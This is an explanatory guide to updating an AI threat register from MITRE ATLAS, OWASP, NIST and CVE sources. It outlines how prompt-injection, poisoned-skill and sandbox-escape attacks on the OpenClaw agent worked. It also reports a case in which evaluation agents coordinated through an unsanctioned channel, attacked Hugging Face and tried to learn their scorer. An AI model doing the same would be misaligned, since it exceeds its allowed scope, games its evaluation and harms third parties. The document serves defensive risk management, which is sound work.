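Researchers uploaded a skill with a hidden malicious prompt to ClawdHub, a site where developers share skills. An agent that executed the skill could run code the researchers chose on the user's machine. The researchers also exploited weaknesses in the site's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. A download count is poor evidence of safety if the uploader can influence it, and perhaps also poor evidence of how many people installed the skill.

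The researchers meant this as a demonstration, but criminals were using the same route. Conscia, a security supplier, describes a campaign that placed 341 malicious skills on the site, about 12% of all the skills there. Most of them installed a program that steals data from Macs. Later scans found more than 800 malicious skills.

#### One click on a link

Another researcher found a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that let an attacker take over the computer of an OpenClaw user who clicked a link:

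1. The user opens the attacker's web page.
2. The page makes the user's browser send a request to OpenClaw's gateway, the local program that controls the agent.
3. That request changes the agent's settings, so that it no longer asks the user for confirmation.
4. The attacker then makes the agent leave its sandbox, the restricted area that should contain it, and run commands directly on the computer.

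The attack takes milliseconds. Conscia says it worked even on installations that accepted connections only from the same computer. That setting normally blocks outsiders, but here the request came from the user's own browser, which runs on that computer.

#### Remote control through a web page

HiddenLayer, a security company, showed that a web page could contain text imitating the special markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model. The model treated the text as genuine and called a tool that could run any command. The resulting script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts, so the attacker could keep sending new orders from a remote server even after the web page was closed.

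#### Disclosure, fix and report

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | Exposed control interfaces |
| 26 January | Poisoned skill |
| 29 January, judging by the version number | OpenClaw 2026.1.29 fixes CVE-2026-25253 |
| 1 February | One-click takeover through CVE-2026-25253 |
| 3 February | Remote control through a web page |
| 9 February | MITRE publishes its investigation |

The case dates come from MITRE. Conscia identifies the version that contains the fix but gives no calendar date. If the version number is a date, anyone who updated immediately had the fix three days before MITRE's date for the case and eleven days before MITRE's report. Although MITRE worked fast, organisations still needed to install updates as well as read its report.

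#### What MITRE mapped

MITRE matched what it found to 14 techniques under nine tactics, if the two kinds of supply chain compromise count separately.

| Tactic | Techniques | Mitigations listed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application; Drive-by Compromise; AI Supply Chain Compromise through software or a model | Guardrails, tighter permissions, limits on tool use with untrusted data, access control for models |
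| Execution | User Execution: Malicious Link; LLM Prompt Injection | Guardrails and tool limits for injection; none yet for links |
| Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Guardrails, memory hardening, logging, separated components, tighter permissions |
| Privilege Escalation | Escape to Host | None yet |
| Defense Evasion | Modify AI Agent Configuration | None yet |
| Credential Access | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Tighter permissions |
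| Collection | Data from AI Services | Human approval |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool | Human approval, guardrails, tool limits |
| Impact | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Tighter permissions, guardrails, tool limits, human approval |

MITRE was still investigating mitigations for three of the techniques, which is reasonable given how soon it published. A team that copies the table into its register should leave those mitigation fields open and check later ATLAS releases.

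MITRE says it discovered seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw, but five of the techniques in the table, including AI Agent Context Poisoning and Modify AI Agent Configuration, had been in ATLAS since September 2025. MITRE also says that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. The combination of weaknesses in one popular product was new, but most of the lessons apply to other agents.

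The investigation is therefore useful even to a company that has never installed OpenClaw. MITRE found that the agent stored web pages, user commands and output from skills in the same memory, without recording how far to trust each item or when it should expire. The shop's assistant has a similar weakness in its customer notes. Besides recording where each note came from, the shop could delete it after, say, 90 days, to limit how long a false note can affect the assistant.

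Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says the team looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. The most common were prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. It is sensible to choose controls that block a step several attacks share. However, four cases are too few to support the word "likeliest" in the title, especially as MITRE used maturity as a stand-in for real-world likelihood, and a technique can be rated Demonstrated because one researcher made it work once.

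#### Was it the first Rapid Response Report?

Cunningham and Dotter say Secure AI helped produce "the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report", but they don't name its subject. It was probably the OpenClaw investigation. MITRE describes that work as "rapid investigations" and as the first in a broader series, and Sundar thanks the leader of the Secure AI project for contributing to it. The link is an inference, because none of the three publications uses the title "Rapid Response Report" for the OpenClaw investigation. The title to search for is the report's actual one, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation*.

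### What flaw notices cover, and what they miss

MITRE's account gives a CVE number for only one of the four OpenClaw cases, so a company can't rely on CVE records alone to learn about attacks on AI.

A CVE record begins when somebody reports a flaw to the product's maker or to another organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers. The published record lists the affected versions, so a program can compare it with an inventory of the software a company runs. This process works well for CVE-2026-25253, because an OpenClaw user running a version older than 2026.1.29 knows to update.

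The owner has to take a control panel off the public internet, because no software update will do that. The poisoned skill was a malicious add-on, so the remedy was to delete it and change any passwords it might have stolen. HiddenLayer's attack exploited the way a model reads instructions and data together. A new version can make such attacks harder but can't rule them out.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a US government agency, keeps a shorter list called Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. To qualify, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it and a clear remedy. The list helps a team with hundreds of unpatched flaws decide where to start. But because of the CVE requirement, it also misses attacks on applications that companies build for themselves.

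#### OWASP's exploit round-ups

OWASP's round-ups include cases that have no CVE number. OWASP (2025) says it finds cases online and through direct reports, which anyone can submit through a form. The round-ups cover documented exploits and research that uncovers vulnerabilities. For each case, OWASP aims to describe the impact, how the attack worked, the relevant Top 10 entries, possible mitigations and any urgent action readers should take.

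SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes three cases from the round-up for the first quarter of 2026, and a CVE feed would have been a poor way to learn about any of them:

- Attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help them break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 GB of tax and voter data. The AI was the attackers' tool, so a notice about a flaw in an AI product would not have described the threat.
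- Researchers showed that an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform could abuse its default permissions to read sensitive data, extract credentials and reach other cloud resources. A customer's remedy is to narrow the permissions.
- A breach at Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies, involved compromised versions of LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to models. Meta paused its work with Mercor. Mercor's clients could have been at risk without running LiteLLM themselves, and a scan of their own software would not have revealed that.

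According to SC Media, OWASP's researchers concluded that many of the risks come from misconfiguration, excessive permissions and poor design rather than traditional software bugs. The OpenClaw cases fit that conclusion, but it is based on selected examples, as OWASP (2026) says the round-up isn't meant to be exhaustive. The next round-up contained only six cases. Some of the selected cases also fall outside the scope of the LLM list, such as a scam in a 2025 round-up in which criminals used a faked voice against banks.

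OWASP's round-ups have become more regular. OWASP called them "semi-regular" in 2025 but has since covered each of the first three quarters of 2026. The first 2026 round-up runs from 1 January to 11 April and the second starts on 1 April, so anyone adding up cases could count one from early April twice. A case from early January was about three months old when the first round-up appeared, so the round-ups are better for finding threats missing from a register than for responding to an attack in progress.

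OWASP matches the cases in its third-quarter round-up to the 2026 editions of its LLM and agentic lists, and adds CVE numbers where they exist. The first-quarter round-up came out before the 2026 LLM list, so any LLM entry numbers in it refer to an older edition.

### NIST's documents

NIST's publications provide vocabulary and recommended practice, but little information about this month's attacks. They are most useful for a threat register when a company is deciding which controls to adopt or has to explain its choices to an auditor. Four of them concern AI security, and they are at different stages.

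#### The attack taxonomy, AI 100-2

AI 100-2 defines terms for attacks on machine learning and defences against them. It covers predictive systems, such as fraud detectors, as well as generative ones. It classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goal and knowledge, and the stage at which the attack takes place. NIST published it in January 2024 and replaced it with a revised edition in March 2025.

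The taxonomy is useful when two teams use the same word differently. An engineer might use "poisoning" to mean any bad document in a retrieval store, while a data scientist might mean corrupted training data. A shared definition helps them decide whether to record one threat in the register or two.

#### The Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1

AI 600-1, the companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, dates from July 2024. It sets out twelve risks of generative AI and suggests actions for each. The actions fall under the framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

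It covers false output, harmful bias and environmental effects as well as attacks, so a security team will need only part of it. A company might use it to decide who approves a new LLM application and what tests that person should ask for.

#### The Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596

NIST also has a general guide to managing cyber risk, the Cybersecurity Framework. IR 8596, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), adapts it to AI. The profile divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks and resisting attackers who use AI. The shop's support assistant belongs in the first area, and the break-in at the Mexican agencies in the third.

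This document is still a draft. NIST published it on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and held three online working sessions in April and May. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) covers a discussion in January, where participants asked for consistent AI terms, practical examples and a profile that stays stable over time. Keeping the profile stable will be hard while products such as OpenClaw can become popular within weeks.

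The name has also changed. In a copy from 14 November 2026, the project page is called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", and the project's status is "Reviewing Comments". The page uses SI for ordinary machine learning and text generators, so the new term doesn't limit the profile to systems more capable than people. The draft keeps the title Cyber AI Profile. Anyone watching for the next version should search for both names and for the number 8596, which is the same under either.

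Seven of the draft's nine authors work at MITRE, including Marissa Dotter, who co-wrote the announcement about ATLAS. Their experience probably improved the draft, but the overlap makes agreement between ATLAS and the NIST profile weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

#### The control overlays

SP 800-53 is NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects controls from it and adjusts them for one kind of system, so organisations don't each have to work through the whole catalogue. NIST is developing overlays for AI, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), and reported on its progress at the January 2026 workshop.

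The overlays could be the most directly useful of the four to a company that already uses SP 800-53, because they would specify controls and not just goals. Until NIST finishes them, a company can use the drafts for ideas but should label anything it takes as provisional, because the wording and numbering may change.

### Release intervals compared

How much of the monitoring a company can automate depends on how often a source publishes updates and in what format. Software can check CVE records against an inventory every day, but a person has to read a new NIST document to find out whether it changes anything. OWASP's 2026 edition also refers readers to ATLAS and NIST, and those references can go out of date if either source changes before the next edition.

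| Source | Content | Release interval | Machine-readable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records | Flaws in specific products | Continuous | JSON |
| CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities | CVE-numbered flaws that attackers have used | Irregular, as evidence arrives | JSON and CSV |
| MITRE ATLAS | Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies | Monthly, as announced in May 2026; about every three months before | YAML and STIX 2.1 |
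| MITRE's rapid investigations | Analysis of a major event or product | As events occur | Written report, with case studies added to ATLAS |
| OWASP exploit round-ups | Selected incidents and research | Quarterly in 2026 | Web articles |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Ten ranked risks | 15 months, then 21 months | Downloadable document |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Terms for attacks and defences | January 2024, revised March 2025 | Written document |
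| NIST AI 600-1 | Generative AI risks and suggested actions | Published July 2024; no fixed interval | Written document |
| NIST IR 8596 | Cybersecurity Framework applied to AI | Draft of December 2025; next version undated | Written document and web version |
| NIST control overlays | SP 800-53 controls adapted to AI | In development | Depends on the final release |

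## How well do the catalogues match, and what do they miss?

OWASP refers its readers to ATLAS and to NIST's documents, but few entries in one catalogue have an exact counterpart in another. Many have several partial matches, or none, because the catalogues cover different things. OWASP lists kinds of risk, such as the disclosure of confidential data. MITRE lists attackers' methods in ATLAS. NIST mostly describes outcomes that an organisation should achieve and controls (specific safeguards) that help achieve them.

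### Prompt injection in three catalogues

Even the risk that should be easiest to match, prompt injection (LLM01), corresponds to more than one ATLAS technique in *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an unofficial guide that links 30 OWASP entries to ATLAS. OWASP and MITRE use almost the same name for this risk, but the guide's matches include both LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) and Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043). The guide explains that some entries need several techniques because an attacker can carry out the same attack in different ways. These two techniques also belong to different stages of an attack, since an attacker has to prepare a malicious input before delivering it.

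A single MITRE technique can also correspond to several OWASP entries. An attack that uses AML.T0051 may lead to a leaked contract, an unwanted refund or code running in an employee's browser, and OWASP has a separate entry for each. OWASP includes false notes in an assistant's memory under LLM01:2026, whereas MITRE lists them as a separate technique.

NIST covers prompt injection in several documents. AI 100-2 defines its direct and indirect forms. AI 600-1 discusses both under Information Security and suggests mock attacks to test for them. These tests support Measure 2.7 of the AI Risk Management Framework, under which an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI systems. SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls, includes Least Privilege (AC-6), which predates LLM applications but limits what a successful injection can do.

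For row SA-04 of the invented shop's register, the unearned refund, the entries would be useful in different ways.

| Catalogue | Entry | Use to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's LLM list | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | A name for the risk, with general defences |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection | A method to test, by sending the assistant an email with hidden instructions |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Measure 2.7 | An outcome to show, with records of who tested the assistant and what they found |
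| NIST SP 800-53 | AC-6 Least Privilege | A control to build, such as a credential that works only on the verified sender's orders |

These entries aren't interchangeable. Measure 2.7 concerns evaluation and documentation, so if the shop ran the test and recorded that the assistant failed, it would have good evidence for that measure but none that its refunds were safe.

### The appendix and the crosswalk

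In the 2025 edition, OWASP put links to other frameworks inside each entry. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition instead has a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks. OWASP states which version of the framework each mapping uses and cites that version in a list of sources.

| Framework | Publisher | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | MITRE | Methods of attacking AI systems |
| ATT&CK | MITRE | Methods of attacking ordinary computer systems |
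| CWE | MITRE | Types of weakness in software and hardware |
| AI 600-1 | NIST | Risks of generative AI, with suggested actions |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Outcomes for managing AI risk |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Risks of agents |
| GenAI Data Security | OWASP | Risks to data in generative AI |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association | Controls for AI systems |
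| AI Vulnerability Scoring System | OWASP | A method of scoring severity |

Three of the nine frameworks that SC Media calls external come from OWASP itself, and all nine come from four organisations. A risk that maps to six of them therefore doesn't have six independent endorsements. The scoring system also differs from the others because it helps a team judge how serious a flaw is rather than listing risks to match.

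OWASP's larger *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), dated 1 September, followed a month later. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU AI Act as well as ATLAS and NIST's documents. OWASP says organisations can use it to find which controls address a risk and where their coverage has gaps.

In September, OWASP called the crosswalk new, but it probably grew out of an existing project. PkgStats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, an index page for a software package, describes an April 2026 version with 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks. The code belonged to emmanuelgjr, the developer whose incident dataset is almost the same size as OWASP's. If OWASP adopted one of this developer's projects, the similar incident totals seem less likely to be a coincidence, but that doesn't prove the datasets are linked.

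The April version used the 2025 edition of the LLM list, but one of its files, LLM_EUAIAct.md, had no year in its name. Readers should check which edition a row's LLM numbers come from before copying it.

### What a mapping proves

A mapping records someone's judgement that two entries are related, based on the versions available at the time. One entry may not cover everything in the other, and a company may not have carried out either.

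NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a page that collects mappings submitted by users of the AI Risk Management Framework, warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't mean that NIST endorses the other resource, or that either resource fully covers the other. NIST requires a submitted crosswalk to reflect the contents of NIST's framework accurately. The listing rules don't require the same for the other document, so a reader has to check whether the crosswalk represents it accurately.

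Entries with similar titles can require very different things. The Art of Service, a company that sells compliance material, found this when it reviewed its own published mappings. Its *Cross-Framework Mapping* gives an example from C5, a German standard for cloud providers. The company had linked C5's criterion "Access to cloud customer data" to eight other frameworks' rules on restricting access. The criterion requires a provider to notify customers within 72 hours when someone accesses their data, but it doesn't restrict access, so a provider could have excellent access restrictions and still have no way to send that notice.

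The shop could make a similar mistake with Least Privilege (AC-6) if an auditor asks how it deals with Excessive Agency. It might find AC-6 in a crosswalk and produce evidence that employees can open only the files they need. The evidence is genuine, but the refund tool may still run under an account that can refund any customer's order. The shop has to show how AC-6 applies to that account.

Quick coverage scores have the same weakness. According to PkgStats, users of the April crosswalk could select the frameworks they had implemented and see their gaps "in 60 seconds", and could upload the results of security tools to validate the answer. Without the upload, such a score shows at best that a framework contains a relevant control. This is useful for finding subjects nobody has considered, but it doesn't detect controls that someone documented and never built.

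Errors also compound when people chain mappings. Suppose 80% of the links in each table correctly match two requirements. If the errors are independent, a chain through two tables is right 64% of the time, and a chain through three only 51%. A team that wants to know how an OWASP risk relates to an ISO control should compare the two texts directly, even if existing tables link them through NIST.

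Even a single table can link entries that only loosely match. A crosswalk on NIST's site matches the AI Risk Management Framework to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It links Govern 1.6, which requires mechanisms to inventory AI systems, to five ISO entries about resources, such as data, tools and people. A company could document all those resources for the AI systems it knows about and still have no inventory that would help it find a system it had forgotten.

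### How mappings go stale

Invicti says pinned versions keep the references from drifting as frameworks change. Pinning lets an auditor look up the same text years later and see what OWASP's mapping meant when it was published, but it also leaves the appendix steadily further behind the current frameworks.

On 13 October 2026, within ten weeks of OWASP's August appendix, MITRE released ATT&CK version 20. It added AI-focused techniques for attacks on company systems, which the appendix can't include. ATLAS has monthly releases, so it may have changed sooner. The NIST crosswalk above has a related problem, because its title refers to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Anyone using it has to check each clause against the published standard.

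MITRE publishes a detailed list of changes with each ATT&CK release, and the categories in it show how differently a mapping can fail.

| Change to the other framework | Effect on an existing mapping |
|---|---|
| New entry | The mapping omits it, and every old link still works |
| Revised entry | The link works, but the two texts may no longer correspond |
| Revocation, where a different entry takes over | The link needs to point to the replacement |
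| Deprecation, with no replacement | Someone has to decide whether the threat still needs a match |
| Deletion | The link leads nowhere |

New entries are the easiest to miss, because a program that checks for broken links won't flag them. Deprecated entries can also return, as in version 20, when MITRE restored a technique for attacks on mobile phones that it had last included in version 11.

The crosswalk covers more frameworks than the appendix, so it offers more places to look for possible controls but needs more upkeep. If each of its 25 frameworks changed once a year, its maintainers would have a revision to examine about every two weeks. They can correct it between editions of the Top 10, an advantage over the appendix, but readers who cite it should include its date or version. The appendix is the better source for a contract or an audit, where both sides need the same fixed text.

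### Testing the LLM list against ATLAS cases

*Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026), a paper for the Americas Conference on Information Systems (AMCIS), also compared OWASP's list with recorded attacks, using 52 ATLAS case studies. The researchers used directed content analysis, which means they started with categories from an existing framework, in this case OWASP's ten risks, and looked for them in each case study. They probably used the 2025 edition of the list, since OWASP published the 2026 edition only in August.

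Ogbanufe and Agrawal found "substantial but uneven alignment" and identified three kinds of gap.

Some OWASP categories are underrepresented in ATLAS. Misinformation is probably one of them, because MITRE's case studies describe attacks, and a model can invent a returns policy without any attacker. A team that planned its tests only from ATLAS might never check whether code acts on false model output. But, as with OWASP's incident counts, a shortage of cases doesn't establish how serious a risk is.

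Other vulnerabilities are specific to a modality, meaning a type of input such as text, images or sound. MITRE's ATLAS covers every kind of AI, including face recognition systems, and an attack on one of those may not fit in a list about language models. OWASP has since narrowed this gap by adding instructions hidden in images and audio to its Prompt Injection entry, but it still doesn't try to cover a camera system without a language model.

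The remaining gap is how attackers prepare. ATLAS lists what they do before they touch the victim's application, such as reading published research about its AI or acquiring a similar model to practise on. OWASP's list leaves this out because it describes what can go wrong in the application. The omission matters little for the shop, which can't stop anyone from studying a public model at home. It matters more for a bank that trains its own fraud detector, because the bank can decide how much to publish about the system.

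The comparison can't show that either catalogue is complete. OWASP's categories are so broad that a coder can place almost any attack on an LLM application under at least one of them, which made some alignment inevitable. MITRE also chose which cases to publish, and an attack missing from both catalogues would not appear in the results.

### Component or actor

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers some of the ground between OWASP's LLM list and ATLAS. OWASP (2025) announced it on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work with input from over 100 people in the field. Its identifiers begin with ASI. The table's last column matches each entry to the 2026 LLM list by subject alone, and OWASP's own appendix may match them differently.

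| Agentic entry | What goes wrong | Closest LLM entry |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | LLM01 |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | LLM03 |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent gains or misuses access rights | LLM03 |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, plug-in or agent from outside is compromised | LLM04 |
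| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that nobody meant it to run | LLM10 |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False or malicious content in memory distorts later behaviour | LLM01, LLM05 |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from each other | None close |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None close |
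| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent seems trustworthy | LLM07 |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended function or scope | LLM03, in part |

OWASP distinguishes between a model that is only a component and one that has become an actor. Mend.io applies this distinction by asking whether each AI system can call tools or other systems, whether it carries information from one session to the next, what it can write to, and what depends on that. It advises companies to list their systems by these abilities rather than by which OWASP document seems to apply.

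That is good advice, because a system's role can change quickly. If the shop's assistant had started by drafting replies for staff to send, it would have been a component. It would have become an actor once a developer connected the refund tool, even with the same model and system prompt. A company that assigned each system to a list only when it was built would miss the change.

The line between the LLM list and the agentic list isn't strict. Excessive Agency is on the LLM list, although it applies only to models that can take actions. Invicti notes that OWASP added references to the agentic list in that entry and in Unbounded Consumption. A team gains little by arguing over which list a threat belongs on, as long as somebody records it.

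### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most entries in these catalogues describe an attack on an AI system or a mistake by a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, with no outside attacker directing them.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. In a separate account published in August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's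 scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

OWASP's entries fit this to very different degrees.

| Entry | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | Good | The agents could act beyond the evaluation, and the entry applies whatever the cause |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Good | The agents went outside their authorised scope |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Partial | Hundreds of agents took part, but a shared effort isn't quite a spreading fault |
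| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Partial | The main failure was that a channel existed at all, more than that its messages were insecure |
| LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | Partial | One agent's messages became another's input, but that doesn't explain how the first agent began |
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Poor | No outsider redirected the agents |
| LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure | Poor | The entry concerns input hidden from users, whereas the agents wanted to learn about a scorer |

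The Excessive Agency category fits well, but the usual fixes are less suitable. OWASP advises developers to remove functions that a task doesn't need, but an evaluation of hacking ability needs hacking tools. Requiring human approval for every command would also defeat the purpose of the test. The remaining fix is to limit permissions, especially the agents' access to systems outside the evaluation and to each other. OWASP's advice on containing a model that someone has tricked also applies when no one has tricked the model.

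MITRE built ATLAS to describe attacks on AI systems, but in the Hugging Face intrusion AI agents were the attackers. ATT&CK suits Hugging Face's defenders better, since the steps of an intrusion can look much the same whether a person or an agent carries them out. ATT&CK's version 20 includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, but people ran that campaign. An analyst could label the individual steps at Hugging Face and still have no good entry for why they happened, because a wish to understand a scoring program isn't among an intruder's usual aims.

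NIST's outcomes fit more easily because they apply even without an attacker. Manage 2.4 requires an organisation to have ways to disengage or deactivate an AI system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use. A switch-off mechanism is of little use until someone knows which system to switch off, and OpenAI identified its agents only a week after the attack ended. The outcome is also so general that it would fit almost any AI failure, and it would not prompt a team to check whether isolated agents can leave messages for one another.

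The right label also depends on whose register it is. For OpenAI, the threat is that its own agents exceed their limits. Hugging Face faced an intrusion from outside, which OWASP's LLM list barely covers unless one of Hugging Face's own LLM applications was involved. A company that downloads models from Hugging Face has a possible Supply Chain threat (LLM04:2026), because an intruder might be able to alter a file that the company later installs.

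## How does a new advisory become a change in the register?

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI needs one row in its threat register, Hugging Face needs a different one, and the invented shop may need none. Each company has to compare the news with its own systems to work out what it needs. The eight-step procedure below draws on guidance from NIST and OWASP and works for any kind of advisory.

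NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists its outcomes for risk assessment under ID.RA and those for inventories under ID.AM. The draft Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues, adapts these outcomes to AI, but the general versions are already final. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) explains how to carry out an assessment and keep it current.

OWASP's contribution is COMPASS, which is both a method and a spreadsheet. OWASP's *Threat Defense COMPASS 1.0* says it covers attackers who use AI, a company's own use of products such as Copilot, and AI projects still at the proposal stage. The handbook, OWASP's *Threat Defense COMPASS RunBook* (2025), came out on 10 September 2025. According to Elevate's *OWASP GenAI Security*, a guide from a consultancy, the method follows the OODA loop, a decision cycle whose letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act. A team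 works through seven steps:

1. Define which system it is assessing.
2. Gather the architecture, data flows and model details.
3. Look for threats with OWASP's checklists.
4. Assess how exposed the system is.
5. Choose mitigations.
6. Document the findings and the remaining risk.
7. Repeat the assessment as the system and the threats change.

COMPASS starts from a system and looks for threats. A team responding to an advisory has to work in the opposite direction, from the threat to the systems it affects, but it will still have most of the information it needs if it has been through COMPASS once.

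### The eight steps

The last column gives the basis for each step. "Synthesis" marks anything that goes beyond what NIST and OWASP set out.

| Step | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive | Log the advisory, with its date and version | ID.RA-02 on threat intelligence; ID.RA-08 on vulnerability disclosures |
| 2. Classify | Decide whether it is a flaw notice, a catalogue revision or new guidance | Synthesis |
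| 3. Check the inventory | Look for the affected models, tools and data stores | ID.AM-02 on software and services; ID.AM-07 on data; COMPASS |
| 4. Trace the path | Follow the attack through the threat model | ID.RA-03 on recording threats; SP 800-30; COMPASS |
| 5. Test the controls | Try the attack against the existing defences | ID.RA-01 on validating vulnerabilities; a test before each new score is synthesis |
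| 6. Rescore | Judge likelihood and impact again | ID.RA-04 and ID.RA-05; SP 800-30; COMPASS |
| 7. Assign an owner | Name the person who must act | ID.RA-06 on planning and tracking responses; one named owner per row is synthesis |
| 8. Record | Write down the result, the reason and the source version | ID.RA-07 on recording changes; SP 800-30; the source version is synthesis |

#### Classify, then check the inventory

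The type of advisory determines where most of the work is. For a flaw notice, the team mainly needs to know which version of the product it runs. For a catalogue revision, it compares the new text with the old, corrects its labels and looks for attack paths it hadn't considered. New guidance mostly affects the controls. If the shop likes a recommendation in the Agent Control Standard, the score stays the same until somebody has built and tested the control.

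An inventory for the support assistant could be as short as this:

| Component | Details to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version and the date the shop last changed it |
| Policy store | Milvus 2.6.8, on the shop's own server |
| Session notes | Location, who can read them and how long the shop keeps them |
| Refund tool | Written by the shop; uses a credential for the payment system |
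| Parcel-tracking tool | Run by a delivery company; receives an order reference |

A company that uses training data, adapters or model files from outside should list them too.

#### Trace the path and test the controls

For the support assistant, the team traces the path by following the data from the first email to the stored summary and looking for places where the attacker's text or request could enter. A more formal method is the attack tree, a diagram that starts with the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. *Question 3*, a guide from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which also worked on ATLAS, explains how to match security features to the tree's branches using published mappings to ATT&CK. The team still has to decide which features suit its own systems.

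The test should cover the control separately from the model. If the shop emails its assistant a hidden instruction and the model ignores it, the refund code has not been tested. A tester should also send a forged refund request straight to the refund code, as though the model had already been fooled. This takes a few minutes and, unlike a test through the model, gives the same result every time.

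#### Rescore

COMPASS scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. According to Elevate, an impact of 1 is low and 5 is critical, while a likelihood of 1 is unlikely and 5 is highly likely. Organisations can change the scale, and they should at least define it, because two people can mean very different things by "likely". The shop might use these typical values:

| Score | Chance in the next year | Cost if it happens |
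|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | £100 |
| 2 | 5% | £1,000 |
| 3 | 20% | £10,000 |
| 4 | 50% | £100,000 |
| 5 | 90% | £1,000,000 |

SP 800-30 divides likelihood into the chance that somebody attempts an attack and the chance that the attempt causes harm. Advisories often affect only one of these. If a researcher publishes a working example of an attack, more people will try it, but the shop's refund checks are as strong as before. A flaw in the refund checks would make each attempt more likely to cause harm without increasing the number of attempts.

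#### Assign an owner and record the result

The owner of a row in the register should be someone who can change the control. For the refund limit, that is the head of support systems. If the row is assigned to a security analyst who can only send reminders, it will become overdue.

The team should record a result for every advisory, including those that change nothing. It can keep these results in a separate log, so that the register contains only threats.

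| Result | Example from the shop's log |
|---|---|
| Not applicable | CVE-2026-54019 in Open WebUI: the inventory shows no copy |
| Applicable, no change | EchoLeak: no Copilot, but the method resembles SA-04; staff retested the controls and they held |
| Row changed | OWASP's 2026 edition: labels corrected |
| Row added | A new ATLAS technique: a path nobody had recorded |
| Unknown | The LiteLLM compromise: a supplier hasn't said whether it uses the tool |

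A "not applicable" decision is worth recording because it can stop being true. If a developer installs Open WebUI next spring, a search of the log will bring up the old flaw and the version that fixed it. Without an entry, nobody can tell later whether the team checked the advisory or missed it. The entry needs to give the fact behind the decision, such as "no copy in the inventory of 1 November".

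An "unknown" entry also needs an owner and a date. A team in a hurry will be tempted to enter "not applicable" when nobody could find out whether the advisory applies.

### Case one: OWASP renumbers an entry

Row SA-02 of the shop's register covers accidental refunds, where the assistant misreads an email and refunds the wrong order. Somebody labelled it "LLM06" in early 2025, when that number still meant Excessive Agency, but didn't include the year.

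The row looks correct, but if the shop's reporting program takes its titles from the current list, the refund threat now appears under Unbounded Consumption. The person who manages the model bill may receive it and test the token limits, which have no effect on refunds to the wrong order. A coverage report would also wrongly show both that the shop had dealt with Unbounded Consumption and that it had nothing under Excessive Agency.

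To correct the row, somebody has to read the threat description and check when the shop wrote it. The date alone isn't enough, since people go on using old lists. Strategize Your Career's *Your AI assistant is a security risk*, a blog post for developers about the risks in 2026, goes through the 2025 entries, though it includes the year in each number so readers can tell which list it uses. In a still older row, LLM06 could have a third meaning, because it was Sensitive Information Disclosure in the 2023 list.

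| Field | Before | After |
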